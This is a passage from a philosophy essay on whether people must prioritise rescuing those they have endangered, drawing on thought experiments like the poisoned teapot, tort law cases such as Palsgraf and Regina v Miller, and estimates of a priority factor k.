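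All this explains why the woman should not have poisoned the tea. It explains less about whom she should help afterwards, though one could try to extend it. Preston-Roedder thinks it is appropriate not to fear people whose company does not raise one's total risk of harm. Someone who carries bottles raises that risk a little, but she raises it less if she can be relied on to warn whoever is about to tread on her broken glass before she warns anyone else. This policy leaves Ben no worse off than he would be without her, since nobody else would have warned him. The extension gives Anna something that Ben lacks, but only if we measure everyone's risk against what it would be without the agent, and an impartialist has no reason to accept that baseline.

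Bernard Williams's example of the lorry driver is closer to the teapot. The driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, and Williams observed that we often still ascribe some responsibility to him. Unruh thinks that the woman who mistook arsenic for sugar should likewise take responsibility for what she did. Drawing on Susan Wolf's work on moral luck, she argues that we are responsible for our own actions in a way that we are not responsible for anyone else's, and that without a sense of this we could hardly see ourselves as individual agents who deliberate, decide and deal with others. Steuwer similarly argues that someone with no special responsibility for her own actions would have to treat them as merely parts of a web of causes, and could understand remorse only as an irrational and unpleasant feeling. But a person who has done harm thinks of it as a flaw in how she has lived,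 not as a bad thing that happened to her.

Williams and Wolf offer more support for a priority in aiding than Scheffler does, because the driver's act is in the past and still concerns him in a special way. Suppose the child he hit is alive but badly hurt, a falling branch has hurt another child just as badly, and he can take only one of them to hospital. If he tossed a coin, we might wonder whether he had grasped that he caused the first child's injuries. Jeff McMahan, whom Unruh quotes, makes a similar point about a guest at a pool party who accidentally knocks another guest into the water. McMahan argues that the guest who knocked him in has an additional reason to save the drowning man, because otherwise he will have caused the man's death as well as failed to save him.

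Still, the driver could take responsibility for the harm in other ways. He could feel remorse, visit the child's parents and answer their questions, even if he had taken the other child to hospital. What we should feel about an act is a separate question from what we should do next, as Steuwer points out in discussing how later events can affect whether a person should regret a choice. An impartialist can therefore accept everything Williams and Wolf say about the driver's feelings and still want him to toss the coin. Even if their idea does bear on whom he should help, it doesn't obviously justify Hanna's verdict, on which the poisoner lets two people drown. To see ourselves as agents, we may need to give our own conduct some special weight, but enough weight to break ties would suffice.

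### The agent's body

Fiona Woollard's argument, like Quinn's, starts from what it takes for a person's body to belong to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks this requires both a ban on harming the body and a limit on other people's claims to use it when they need it. If a person always had to put her body at the service of whoever needed it most, it would not really be hers, so the person also needs permission to allow some harm.

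This permission is weaker when the agent herself is the danger. Woollard argues that I must make greater sacrifices to save someone when "my body or my past behaviour" has put her at risk. A stranger's need for rescue from a pond intrudes on my life from outside, but if I have to stop my own poison from killing someone, I cannot complain of intrusion in the same way, because I am part of the trouble. Many people would agree that a poisoner should be prepared to ruin her car to reach her victim in time, even if she need not ruin it to reach a stranger in a pond.

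But Woollard's argument directly supports a conclusion about how much an agent must give up, not about whom she should help first. The two can be connected when helping requires a sacrifice. Suppose you could protect either Anna or Ben, but only by breaking your arm. On Woollard's view, you might have to accept the broken arm for Anna's sake but not for Ben's, though a broken arm would be a lot to ask to prevent a cut foot. If you are willing to break your arm anyway, it seems you should do it for the person who can demand it of you. This is not certain, because we often excuse people who break a promise in order to carry out a heroic rescue that nobody could have demanded.

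When helping takes no more than a shout, you don't need permission to stand by. You have to shout to somebody, and self-ownership gives you no reason to choose Anna. So if Woollard's argument were the whole basis of the priority, the priority would grow with the burden of helping and disappear when helping took no effort. That would be awkward for anyone who accepts Hanna's verdict, since the verdict doesn't seem to depend on how much either rescue would burden the poisoner.

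### Spasms and gusts of wind

Persson raises a problem about where the self-other divide falls. In his Spasm case, an agent has her finger on the trigger of a gun and feels a spasm coming on. She can suppress it, but if she doesn't, her finger will contract and the gun will kill a man called Vic. Persson counts failing to suppress the spasm as letting oneself do harm, even though the killing would be unintentional. Now suppose that a second loaded gun is lying on a shelf, and a gust of wind is about to knock it down and fire it at someone else. She could steady that gun just as easily, but she has time to stop only one of the shots.

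The self-other divide implies that she should attend to her finger first. Persson finds this incredible, writing that the twitch's being "internal rather than external to us cannot make any moral difference". She chose neither the twitch nor the wind. If it is arbitrary to give Vic priority because the cause of his death would be inside the agent's body, then the self-other divide looks arbitrary too, at least when we draw it around the body.

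Jonathan Bennett seems to deny that a spasm is something we do in the relevant sense. He describes an agent who lets the spasm run its course as allowing harm. Defenders of the divide can then agree with Persson that the twitch and the wind are on a par, but insist that putting poison in a teapot is different. On this reply, however, if you dropped the bottle because your hand shook, your part in Anna's danger begins to look like the wind's part in Ben's. You chose to carry the bottle, so perhaps some of what you did was voluntary enough to count, but then we need to know how voluntary an action must be.

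Woollard, by contrast, accepts that spasms are things we do in a wide sense, and argues that this sense matters morally because our special relationship with our own bodies makes us specially responsible for what they do. Her reply has some appeal. If I can refuse other people the use of my hand because it is mine, it would be odd for me to disown what it does. But someone who already thinks the twitch and the gust are on a par is unlikely to change her mind because the twitch occurred in the agent's own body.

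Unruh regards all this as a further question, which defenders of the divide can leave open. One can be unsure whether a spasm belongs to one's agency but quite sure that poisoning someone's tea does. The teapot case also doesn't depend on the boundary of the body. By the afternoon the poison and the pond are both outside the woman's body, so if she has a special reason to deal with the poison, it comes from what she did in the morning and not from where the danger is now. Persson's objection therefore weakens accounts that rest on the body much more than those that rest on what the agent chose to do.

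### The charge of self-indulgence

Persson's other objection applies to both kinds of account. In Hanna's case, two people drown, and the agent thereby avoids having killed anyone. Persson finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in such concern about whether one has killed anyone oneself. He asks why you should care especially about your own violations of people's rights, rather than about everyone's violations in proportion to how stringent each right is. Thomas Nagel similarly asked what gives a man the right to put the purity of his soul above the lives of many other people.

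The charge fits a person who thinks morality is about minimizing her own violations. Kamm's Guilty Agent case illustrates her reasoning. You have set a bomb that will kill five people, and you now regret it. The only way to save them is to shoot a sixth person and put her body over the bomb. If all you wanted was to have killed as few people as possible, you would shoot her, because you would then have killed one person instead of five.

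Steuwer agrees that this would be self-indulgent, and thinks it comes from asking the wrong question. An agent who has to act should ask "What should I do?" The person who shoots has instead asked what she should end up having done, which is a question about her own moral record. The right question directs her attention to the other people and what each of them could complain about. The sixth person could complain about being killed by her. The five could complain that she is failing to save them and that she put them in danger. But nothing she does now would be an act of killing the five, and Steuwer thinks the sixth person's complaint is stronger. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2022), the journal version of this argument, presents it as an answer both to the Guilty Agent case and to the charge of excessive self-concern.

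Steuwer argues that the number of people you would save makes no difference because you owe your obligation to each of the five separately. You must therefore compare the sixth person with each of them in turn, and in every comparison you would be killing one person to save one. Works of art are different because you owe them nothing. If your bomb is about to destroy five paintings by Magritte, and you can shield them only with an equally great Monet, it seems permissible to sacrifice the Monet.

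On this relational account, as Steuwer calls it, the agent's reason comes from her relation to her victim, not from a concern with keeping herself morally pure. Voluntary euthanasia shows the difference. Someone who objects to killing because it would taint her morally would also object to killing a person who wants to die, but someone moved by the victim's complaint would not, because in this case the victim has no complaint.

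We can test the priority in aiding in a similar way. Suppose the man has already drunk the tea, the woman can drive either him or two other dying people to hospital, and he tells her to take the others. If she cares about not having killed anyone, his generosity changes nothing, because he will still die of her poison. If she cares about what he can ask of her, he has released her and she may take the others. The second attitude seems much better. It suggests that if there is a priority, the victim can waive it, so an agent can respect it without being self-indulgent. It does not prove that there is a priority, because a victim can waive only a claim that he has.

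Steuwer bases the ban on harming on our special responsibility for our own actions, and illustrates it with two cases adapted from Nagel. In the first, you are driving an injured stranger, who is in great pain, to hospital when your car breaks down. A frightened woman in a nearby house has locked herself in a room with her car keys, and the only way to bring her out is to twist her grandchild's arm. You should not do it, although the stranger's pain is far worse than the child's would be. In the second, you are simply driving past and see the woman about to twist the child's arm herself. You do not have to stop. The two cases show how much it can matter that a harm would be our own doing. But in both, you have not yet twisted the child's arm, so they don't show whether a child whose arm you twisted earlier should come before another child in equal pain.

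To answer that question, Steuwer extends the special responsibility to our past actions, as an obligation to our victims that resembles our special obligations to a partner. You need not drive a stranger with a sprained ankle to hospital, but you must if you wrongly sprained it. If several people are hurt and you can't take them all, you should take your own victim, just as you should take your partner. Steuwer thinks special obligations get their force from the general obligation not to harm people, so they cannot override other people's valid claims. You may not move your partner up a waiting list for kidneys, because the other patients have a claim that you follow the list. Nor may you kill a bystander to save your own victim, because the bystander has a claim not to be killed. If this were allowed, you would put the bystander in the same danger as your first victim, and would then owe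 her a rescue too.

It is less clear how strong this priority is. Steuwer says in one place that you are required to take your own victim, and in another only that you are allowed to suspend impartiality in her favour. In the example of the injured people, you must also take as many as you can. The priority could then break a tie between two people in equal need, but this doesn't explain why the poisoner should save one person and let two drown. We might get that result by comparing the man with each drowning stranger in turn, as Steuwer compares people in the Guilty Agent case, because the man has the stronger claim each time. But he would have the stronger claim however many strangers were drowning, so this method would give him absolute priority, which few people would accept.

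It also matters who counts as a victim. Steuwer usually writes of people we have wronged, but at one point of people we have put in danger. The woman who filled the teapot from a jar marked "sugar" certainly put the man in danger, but it is doubtful whether she wronged him. If only those we wrong have a special claim on us, she may go to the pond instead, and you may toss a coin between Anna and Ben, provided you were not careless with the bottle.

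## The view that priority is a debt owed to those we endanger or wrong

If you owe Carla £50, you should normally repay her before giving £50 to a stranger who needs it just as much. On the third view, you owe Anna a warning in much the same way, because you put her in danger, while Ben can ask only for the help that anyone in trouble can ask of people nearby.

Hanna sets out a version of this view before rejecting it. As Unruh explains it, we can wrong people merely by exposing them to a threat, even if the harm comes later. The poisoner has therefore wronged the tea drinker before he takes a sip. Most people accept that someone who acts wrongly should try to prevent the resulting harm, or at least reduce it or make up for it, and the poisoner could do this by warning the drinker. This obligation also seems to have the strength that deontologists want. A wrongdoer must help her victims before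 strangers, but she may not kill an innocent person to make amends. The proposal explains why the poisoner should go to the teapot instead of the pond, and why she may not run somebody over on the way.

The comparison with debts leaves it unclear how much priority Anna should have. If your £50 would save a stranger's life today, Carla should wait. The tea drinker can't wait, so an equally urgent debt is a better comparison. Suppose Carla lent you her oxygen cylinder on a mountain and will die unless you return it, but two strangers could survive by sharing it. Many people would say you must return it. But the cylinder belongs to Carla, whereas your warning doesn't belong to anyone before you give it. Defenders of the debt view have to explain how putting someone in danger could give them a comparable claim on what you do next.

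### How a duty can outlast its breach

Philosophers of tort law face a similar problem. Tort law lets people sue, usually for money, over wrongs such as negligence, trespass and libel. These philosophers have to explain why someone who has broken a duty not to injure people should then have a duty to pay them, since it is too late to avoid injuring them. Gardner (2011) argues in *What is Tort Law For?* that the reasons for a duty remain after someone breaks it, and that they support a duty of repair because repair is the next best way to act on them. He calls this the continuity thesis.

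Gardner takes an example from Neil MacCormick, another legal philosopher. A father has promised to take his children to the beach today, but one of his students is in serious trouble and needs him for most of the day. He is right to help the student. Still, he ought to take the children tomorrow if he can, even if he makes no new promise. This can't be the duty he had before, which was to go today. Gardner argues that we either perform a duty or we don't, but we can satisfy the reasons behind it more or less fully. One reason to keep the promise was to avoid disappointing the children, and the father can still shorten their disappointment by taking them tomorrow.

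Similarly, if one reason not to injure people is that injuries make their lives worse, then someone who has injured Anna can still act on that reason by paying for her treatment and lost wages. Gardner also considers the suggestion that duties of repair exist to deter wrongdoing. He finds it unsatisfying because such a duty deters people only if it is widely followed, so the more people ignored it, the less reason anyone would have to repair the harm they had done.

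Another of his examples is closer to the case in which Anna has not yet reached the glass. You have a duty to pay for a bus journey before you make it. If you have paid too little, you can still comply by getting off at the stop your money covers and walking the rest. If you ride on, you have broken the duty and should pay the difference later. Suppose your duty to Anna is not to injure her, rather than merely not to drop glass. While she is still walking toward the bottle, you have not broken it. Warning her would be a last-moment way to comply, like getting off the bus early.

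This gives a possible argument from the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing to the priority of preventing harms we cause. If the reasons against injuring Anna were stronger than the reasons to help Ben, and those same reasons now support warning her, then warning her should take priority. But the argument assumes that the reasons against injuring Anna were stronger to begin with. Someone who thinks the only reason not to injure Anna is that it would hurt her will see an equally strong reason to warn Ben.

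It is also unclear how much of the original duty's strength remains after the injury. Gardner thinks that having a duty is itself a reason of special force, but that once you have broken the duty, this reason no longer supports anything you can still do. The strength of your new duty of repair depends on the reasons that are left. If those are mainly about Anna's quality of life, a passer-by has them too. Some critics complain that the continuity thesis gives wrongdoing too small a part in justifying duties of repair, and *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) tries to rebut them. The complaint has some force here, because a defender of priority needs to explain why you in particular should repair Anna's injury.

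Gardner holds that an injustice is in principle everyone's business, not only the wrongdoer's, and that anyone has reason to help ensure that the wrongdoer makes repair or that somebody else, such as an insurer, does so on her behalf. Suppose Anna and Ben have both cut their feet, you have fainted, and a passer-by can drive only one of them to a doctor. If your reason to help Anna first is purely agent-relative, it gives the passer-by no reason to choose her. If it is a debt of the kind Gardner describes, the passer-by might have a reason to help Anna first on your behalf. I doubt many people would feel that she should. Perhaps a volunteer can't act on your behalf without your authority, in which case you could owe Anna the lift without strangers having any reason to favour her.

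### The sleepwalker and the drinker

Hanna objects that the restorative proposal cannot account for future harms. Suppose a woman has a condition that will make her violent while sleepwalking unless she buys an expensive drug, but giving the money to charity would prevent much more harm than she would do. Hanna thinks that, intuitively, the woman should buy the drug. Yet she has not wronged anyone, so she has no amends to make. If something else explains why she should prevent her own violence first, it might also explain the teapot case, and we would no longer need to appeal to a debt.

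Unruh replies that we can also have special obligations to people we will foreseeably wrong. Her example is someone prone to drunk driving, who should book a cab even if the fare could save a life elsewhere. She thinks the natural explanation is that he will otherwise wrong the people he endangers. She also compares a woman who has just poisoned a drink with one who knows she will poison a drink in five minutes, perhaps from a compulsion, unless she pours it away now. Unruh sees no moral difference between them, and thinks both owe it to the drink's owner to pour the drink away.

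The cab case is less helpful than it looks. Suppose the drive home would have a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody, while the fare would certainly save a life elsewhere. Putting the cab first would imply a priority factor k of at least 1,000, far more than we needed for the teapot. I suspect we condemn the drinker so readily because he could instead stay sober, or stay at home, and give the fare to charity. If we stipulate that he will certainly drive drunk unless he books the cab, it is much less clear that he should let someone die to pay for it.

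The drinker also differs from the sleepwalker because driving drunk is wrong whatever he did with the fare. We therefore know in advance that he will wrong the people he endangers. The sleepwalker will be asleep when she attacks, so if she wrongs her victims, it is presumably because she could have bought the drug and didn't. But the question in Hanna's case is whether she had to buy it or could give the money away. If she was entitled to give the money away, the attack looks like a misfortune and not a wrong, and she has no future wrong to prevent. So we can't say she owes it to her future victims to buy the drug unless we already know that she should buy it.

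Unruh has a fallback argument for people who doubt that we can owe anything to those we have not yet wronged. If the sleepwalker attacked someone, she would acquire special obligations to that person, and she may have an indirect obligation to avoid that situation. She would not acquire such obligations to people she merely failed to help by not donating. This avoids the puzzle about owing things to future victims, but it gives her a strange reason to buy the drug. An attack that killed a person with no family might leave her with nobody to rescue or compensate, and it would be absurd to think she had less reason to prevent it. If we answer that she should avoid the wrong itself, and not just the obligations that follow, we still have to explain why the attack would be a wrong.

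Gardner's bus passenger suggests a better reply, although he does not discuss sleepwalkers. A duty to pay the fare is already a reason to carry change before you reach the bus stop. A duty not to attack people could likewise be a reason for the sleepwalker to buy the drug before she owes anyone a debt. Gardner notes that such preparations need not be duties themselves, since there may be other ways to comply. The sleepwalker might do just as well with a strong lock on her bedroom door. On this account, the same reasons apply before, during and after the harm. But the priority then comes from the duty not to harm, and the debt is only the form the priority takes after someone fails in that duty.

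### Whether the debt requires fault

Hanna's proposal concerns *wrongful* behaviour, so it seems to exempt the woman who put arsenic in the tea because someone had labelled the jar as sugar. Unruh considers conceding that the woman has weaker special obligations, or none, but this conflicts with the judgment that she too should go to the teapot first. Unruh therefore appeals to the idea that the woman should take responsibility for what she did. That may be right, but the debt then depends on the view that we are specially responsible for our own actions, and no longer on wrongdoing in the ordinary sense.

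Gardner distinguishes *committing a wrong*, which is breaking a duty, from *acting wrongly*, which is doing something unjustified. The father was justified in missing the trip, but he still wronged his children by missing it and owes them another one. The woman could also have wronged the tea drinker without being at fault. She wronged him if she had a duty not to poison people, but not if her duty was only to take reasonable care not to poison them, because she took that care. Negligence in tort law involves only a duty of reasonable care, so people who injure others despite taking such care have not committed that tort.

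We ordinarily judge that people owe compensation for some harms they cause while acting reasonably, but not for others. Lewinsohn (2024), in *'I didn't know it was you'*, points out that if you deliberately destroy $10 worth of someone's property to save your life, you must pay her back, even though you acted reasonably. But if you save your life by exposing her to a 10 per cent chance of death, the law may consider that reasonable too, and then you owe nothing if she dies. Dropping a bottle by accident is more like imposing a risk than like choosing to destroy something, so you might owe Anna no compensation if you took reasonable care. You could still owe her a warning, because compensation only moves a loss from one person to another, while a warning prevents the loss, and here you would only have to shout.

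Kelly (2018) argues in *Reparative Justice* that a duty to repair unjust harms requires some fault, but not the kind of culpability that would make it appropriate to want the person punished. If we apply this to the broken glass, someone who was juggling bottles would owe Anna priority, as would someone who threw one at her feet, but someone whose bag split without warning would not.

We can test this by supposing both bottles are yours. You dropped one because you were juggling, and the other fell when a jogger ran into you. Two strangers are about to step on the glass, one at each bottle, and you can warn only one. I feel some pull toward the person you endangered by juggling, so fault seems to count for something. But if only fault counted, the other person would be in Ben's position, with no more claim on you than someone endangered by a gust of wind. That seems too harsh, so I doubt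 the debt depends entirely on fault.

Unruh gives the poisoner's victim priority even over five strangers, whether the poisoner was malicious, negligent or neither. If she was malicious, she may well owe more of her own money, comfort or safety. But when she can save either her victim or the strangers, the strangers bear the burden of any extra priority she gives him. It would be hard to justify to them that she must let them drown because she was malicious, when she would have rescued them if she had only been careless. Malice therefore seems a better reason for demanding sacrifices from the agent than for raising k.

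A debt also needs a creditor, and the person who creates a danger often doesn't know who that will be. In one of Lewinsohn's examples, a person does something that will endanger whoever is in a certain building at noon tomorrow. All the evidence suggests that Hector will be there and Bertha will be across town, but it turns out to be the other way round. Lewinsohn says that under the common law, the person has wronged Bertha and not Hector. You can therefore owe Anna a warning even if you didn't know she existed when you dropped the bottle.

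But the law does not treat everyone we injure as someone we have wronged. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case from 1928, a railway guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train and dislodged a package of fireworks. The explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing far down the platform. The court held that the guard had not broken any duty to her, because he could not have foreseen a danger to people where she stood. Lewinsohn argues that who counts as a victim depends on social and institutional practices of holding people to account, and that we cannot explain it by appealing to people's interests or rights, or to the agent's disregard for them. If he is right, Anna's standing as your creditor depends partly on a practice that we could have arranged differently, and an impartialist may reasonably ask whether the practice does enough good to justify leaving Ben to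 be cut.

### The law on rescuing people one has endangered

The common law, which England, Canada and the United States share in its main outlines, treats people who create dangers very differently from bystanders. In the standard contrast, a driver who negligently hits a pedestrian is liable, but a bystander who fails to rescue the pedestrian is not (Abraham and Kendrick 2023). Bystanders generally don't even have to give a warning that would put them at no risk. *Recognizing the Importance of Remoteness to the Duty to Rescue* (Lake 1997) takes the usual example from an American legal text. Anyone may legally watch in silence as a blind man steps in front of a car, unless they have a special relationship with him, such as being his employer.

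People who helped to create the danger can't rely on this rule. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, discusses *Newton v Ellis*, an 1855 English case in which the defendant dug a hole in a highway and left it unlit, and the plaintiff was hurt driving his carriage past it at night. The defendant argued that he had merely failed to put up a light, which would have made him no different from anyone else who hadn't lit the hole. The court treated the digging and the failure to light the hole as one complex act. Weinrib calls such cases "pseudo-nonfeasance", and suggests asking whether the *risk* would have existed without the defendant. By that test, you are a bystander to Ben's danger but not to Anna's.

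In *Regina v Miller*, a 1983 House of Lords case, a man fell asleep while smoking in an empty house, and his cigarette set fire to the mattress. He woke up, saw it burning, and went into another room without doing anything about it. The court held him guilty of arson. Lord Diplock saw no rational ground for excluding from criminal liability a failure to take measures within one's power "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created", if one has the state of mind the offence requires. Miller started the fire unintentionally, but he was guilty because of how he acted once he knew about it. A neighbour who saw the flames and walked away would normally have committed no offence. Since smoking in bed is careless, though, the case doesn't show that someone who creates a danger blamelessly has the same duty.

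American law is more explicit on this point. The Restatements of Torts are influential summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the first two, from 1934 and 1965, knowing that someone needs your help does not by itself give you a duty to act, as Linden recounts in *Toward Tort Liability for Bad Samaritans*. Under section 37 of the third (2012), people have no duty of care about risks they did not create, apart from a list of exceptions. One exception, section 39, covers people whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm of a type characteristic of that conduct. They must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if the conduct was "not tortious". A driver whose well-kept lorry breaks down on a blind bend would therefore have to warn the traffic behind him. This is close to the verdict on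 the blameless poisoner.

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that 32 American jurisdictions have adopted the rule but that few cases apply it. *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, a law review article, counts 31, including a jurisdiction if at least one court there has applied the rule and none has rejected it. The article also finds that courts often fail to discuss the rule in cases where it is relevant. We should therefore be careful about treating it as a rule that judges have repeatedly tested and found sound.

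In other places, a bystander can have a duty to rescue someone without having created the danger. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms gives every person whose life is in peril a right to assistance. Others must provide it, or call for it, unless doing so would endanger them or a third person, or they have another valid reason not to. According to Linden, laws requiring easy rescues have been common in Europe for over a century, and five American states, including Vermont and Minnesota, have them too. The American penalties are generally modest, and Hawaii's law rules out civil damages. Laws like these don't specify whom someone should rescue first if she created only one of two dangers, and a court might well accept saving one person as a valid reason for not reaching the other.

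### What the law can show about morality

These rules give the debt view some support. Lawyers who disagree about whether strangers must rescue one another tend to agree that someone who creates a danger must deal with it, and section 39 suggests that many of them don't think this duty depends on fault. They reached this view by thinking about cases such as fires and holes in roads, independently of any theory about Anna and Ben.

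But much of the contrast between creators and bystanders may have little to do with whose suffering matters more to prevent. If fifty people watch someone drown, it is hard to say which of them should pay. Lake finds that courts are more willing to impose a duty when a helpless person is in a remote place and only one defendant, or very few, could easily have helped. In such cases judges have less reason to fear unlimited liability. Heyman (1994), in *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue*, thinks practical difficulties are only part of the explanation, and that there is a deeper uncertainty about whether a legal duty to rescue is justified in principle. Even so, a comment in the second Restatement acknowledges that legal writers had called decisions excusing people who watched others drown "revolting to any moral sense". We can infer very little about whether it is wrong to ignore Ben from the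 fact that it is legal.

The courts in these cases also didn't have to weigh a danger someone had caused against one they hadn't, which is the comparison that matters most here. Nobody argued that Miller should have left his own fire to put out a worse one next door. Any ranking we read into the common law would be absurdly extreme. The poisoner has a legal duty to warn the tea drinker but generally none to rescue strangers, so no number of people in the pond would give her a legal duty to go to them. That would make k infinite in law, and hardly anyone would conclude that it is infinite in morality too.

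The law can also change what we morally ought to do. Gardner's example is the lane markings at the mouth of the Lincoln Tunnel in New York. If the markings help people avoid accidents, crossing them can count as dangerous driving, and so be morally wrong, even when the same manoeuvre would have been harmless without them. Ignoring them is not wrong in that way if they are so confusing that they cause accidents. A law requiring people to deal first with the dangers they create could work similarly. If people rely on the law and it keeps them safer, you may have a moral reason to warn Anna first that you would not have had without it. An impartialist could accept that reason, because it depends on how much suffering the law prevents.

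## How much more suffering elsewhere would outweigh our own harm

Two people can agree that the poisoner should put the tea drinker first but disagree about how many strangers must be drowning in the pond before she should go there instead. One might say three, and the other hundreds. They disagree about the size of the priority factor k, and the cases that philosophers use to argue for the priority also imply rough limits on k.

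### Counting strangers

If the poisoner must warn the tea drinker while two strangers drown, k is above 2. Hanna's argument also has a version with five strangers in the pond, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the intuitive verdict is the same, which puts k above 5. Both bounds assume that she *must* warn him. If she merely *may* warn him in the second version, k could be exactly 5, or either choice might be permissible over a range of numbers.

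Now suppose a ferry with a hundred passengers is sinking, and only the poisoner can radio for help, but the radio is a mile from the teapot. She should go to the teapot only if k is above 100, or above 1,000 if the ferry has a thousand passengers. That choice seems much less secure with a hundred people in danger than with two, and with a thousand it seems wrong and would be hard to justify to the bereaved families. We can't say exactly how many passengers would make the radio the better choice, but a rough answer is still informative. Someone who is confident that she should go to the teapot when five are in danger, and to the radio when a thousand are, has placed k between 5 and 1,000.

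How large k can plausibly be also depends on what justifies the priority. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* (Emet 2010) describes a case in which you can save the life of either a patient you deliberately injured or two patients with similar injuries that someone else inflicted. Emet finds it self-centred to regard your own patient's death as a worse outcome than the other two deaths. He doubts that your own wrongs could deserve vastly more disfavour than other people's, even if they deserved slightly more. If k measured only how much worse a death is when you cause it, k would therefore be barely above 1, and you should save the two. But Emet allows that your patient may have a special claim on you, which could require you to save her even though her death would be no worse. A k of 5 or more is therefore easier to defend as a measure of how strong a claim is than of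 how bad an outcome is.

### Thresholds for killing

Deontologists have discussed numbers mostly in connection with killing, which absolutists never allow and moderates allow when enough is at stake. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two agents. Janik can stop nuclear devices from killing everyone between Washington and Boston only by killing a bystander who has the detonator inside him. Leona, a surgeon, could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Moderates think that Janik may kill and Leona may not, so their k for not starting a harm is at least 5 but no more than several million.

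Other writers give examples within that range. Cook, in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, describes a view that permits one murder to prevent a million comparable murders. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, suggests that a moderate might want someone to kill one innocent person to prevent a thousand killings. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates of the threshold.

These thresholds also limit the priority of rescuing our own victims. If the poisoner may kill one person to save a thousand strangers, she may surely abandon the tea drinker to save them.

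Even when the numbers are large enough, the victim's claim may still count for something. Johnson imagines an entrepreneur, Claudia, who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars she can easily spare. In a smaller version of his case, Janik saves 10,001 people by killing one. Both save 10,000 lives on balance, and Claudia can simply be pleased, but we would worry about Janik's character if he felt the same way. Johnson thinks Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", which combines guilt and anguish with some pride, because the constraint against killing still applied to him when he rightly infringed it. The poisoner should presumably feel something similar if she saved the ferry and left the tea drinker to die. She would also have had a strong reason to send somebody else to the teapot if she could.

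### When the powder may have been sugar

Unruh adds uncertainty in a case called Potential Poisoner. The agent isn't sure whether the white powder she put in the tea was arsenic or sugar. She can either hurry back and pour the tea away or save five strangers who she knows have swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the agent is "at least permitted, if not required" to go back, whether she is 95, 85 or 75 per cent certain that the powder was arsenic.

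The lower bound this sets on k depends on how many people will drink the tea. Unruh models the case on Poisoner, which has one drinker, but she also writes that the agent makes sure she will not have poisoned "the five". With five drinkers and a 75 per cent chance of arsenic, the agent can expect to cause 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 deaths by staying away. For these to outweigh the five strangers, k must be above 5 ÷ 3.75, or about 1.33. With one drinker, she can expect to cause only 0.75 deaths, so k must be above 5 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.67.

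| Chance that it was arsenic | k needed with five drinkers | k needed with one drinker |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | above 1.05 | above 5.26 |
| 85% | above 1.18 | above 5.88 |
| 75% | above 1.33 | above 6.67 |

These values apply if going back is required. If it is only permissible, k could equal the figure in the table. With five drinkers, the case requires little more than a tie-breaker, and someone who rejected Hanna's verdict about the pond could accept it. With one drinker, it requires more than the pond case with five strangers did.

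We can also fix k and ask how likely arsenic must be before the agent should go back. With five drinkers, she should go back if the chance is above 10 per cent when k is 10, or above 1 per cent when k is 100. So if k is 100, a one-in-fifty chance that she put arsenic in the tea is enough that she should let five people die whom she could certainly have saved. That is hard to believe, even for someone who would have sent her to the teapot while the ferry sank with nearly a hundred passengers.

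One response is to lower k. Another is to deny that k should multiply a small risk the same way it multiplies a certain harm. A defender of the debt view might say that she owes the drinkers a special effort only if she really endangered them, which she didn't if the powder was sugar. But she doesn't know whether it was sugar, and she has to decide now. The defender would also have to explain why she may ignore a one-in-fifty chance of owing a debt but not a one-in-four chance. It seems simpler to conclude that k is well below 100.

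### The blocked road

Hanna compares the tea drinkers with someone the poisoner would have to harm now to save them. Five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by driving along a narrow mountain path, over an innocent person who is lying there unconscious. Intuitively, she must not do this, and Unruh has the same reaction to a version with two drinkers.

If letting the five drink the tea were as hard to justify as killing them now, the poisoner would in effect be choosing between killing five and killing one, and she should drive on. So each drinker must count for less than a fifth of what the person on the path counts for:

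k for not starting > 5 × k for stopping

The pond case with five strangers implies that k for stopping is above 5. Anyone who accepts both verdicts therefore needs a k for not starting above 25, which means it would be wrong to run over one person to save twenty-five strangers. Most deontologists would agree with that anyway. The inequality also sets an upper limit on k for stopping. If you think a thousand strangers are just enough to justify killing one person, your k for not starting is 1,000, so your k for stopping must be below 200.

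These sums treat the ban on killing as a very heavy weight, which not everyone accepts. Thomson (1985) writes in *The Trolley Problem* that "rights trump utilities". If the right of the person on the path not to be killed takes priority over any number of lives, the case shows only that this right takes priority over the tea drinkers' claims. It doesn't settle whether one tea drinker outweighs six drowning strangers or six million.

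### Why the present should matter

The verdict on the blocked road reflects Persson's present-self focus, the extra weight given to what an agent does now. He finds this mysterious. By the end of the day, the poisoner will have killed five people if she stops and one if she drives on.

Kamm's Guilty Agent, who can stop her own bomb from killing five people only by shooting a sixth, faces the intrapersonal paradox of deontology. In the better-known paradox, I may not kill one person to prevent someone else from killing five, which is puzzling if killing is so bad. Many deontologists reply that my reason not to kill is agent-relative. Johnson (2019) points out in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* that this reply gives no guidance when I must kill one person to prevent *myself* from killing five.

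In a similar case of Thomson's, an overworked surgeon carelessly gave five patients a chemical that destroyed their organs. He can now save them only by killing a healthy young man who refuses to donate his organs. Thomson thinks the surgeon must let the five die, even though he will then have killed them. She thinks the same if he poisoned them deliberately to inherit their money and has since repented.

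Thomson accepts that killing five people is worse than killing one, and that the surgeon will have done something worse if he doesn't operate. But she argues that this doesn't settle what he may do now, because his choice is between cutting up the young man and letting it become true that he has killed the five, not between killing one and killing five. A different surgeon, who must choose now between poisoning five people and cutting up one, does face a choice between killing five and killing one, and he may cut up the one. Thomson adds that if saving five lives doesn't justify operating on the young man, improving the surgeon's moral record can't justify it either.

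This explains why the surgeon's question is not about his record, but Persson could still ask why a killing should count for less because it is partly in the past. Unruh sketches an answer based on control. Our present choices have special moral weight, on this view, because we have direct access to what we are deliberating about now and direct control over what we choose, but usually less control over what we did earlier or will do later.

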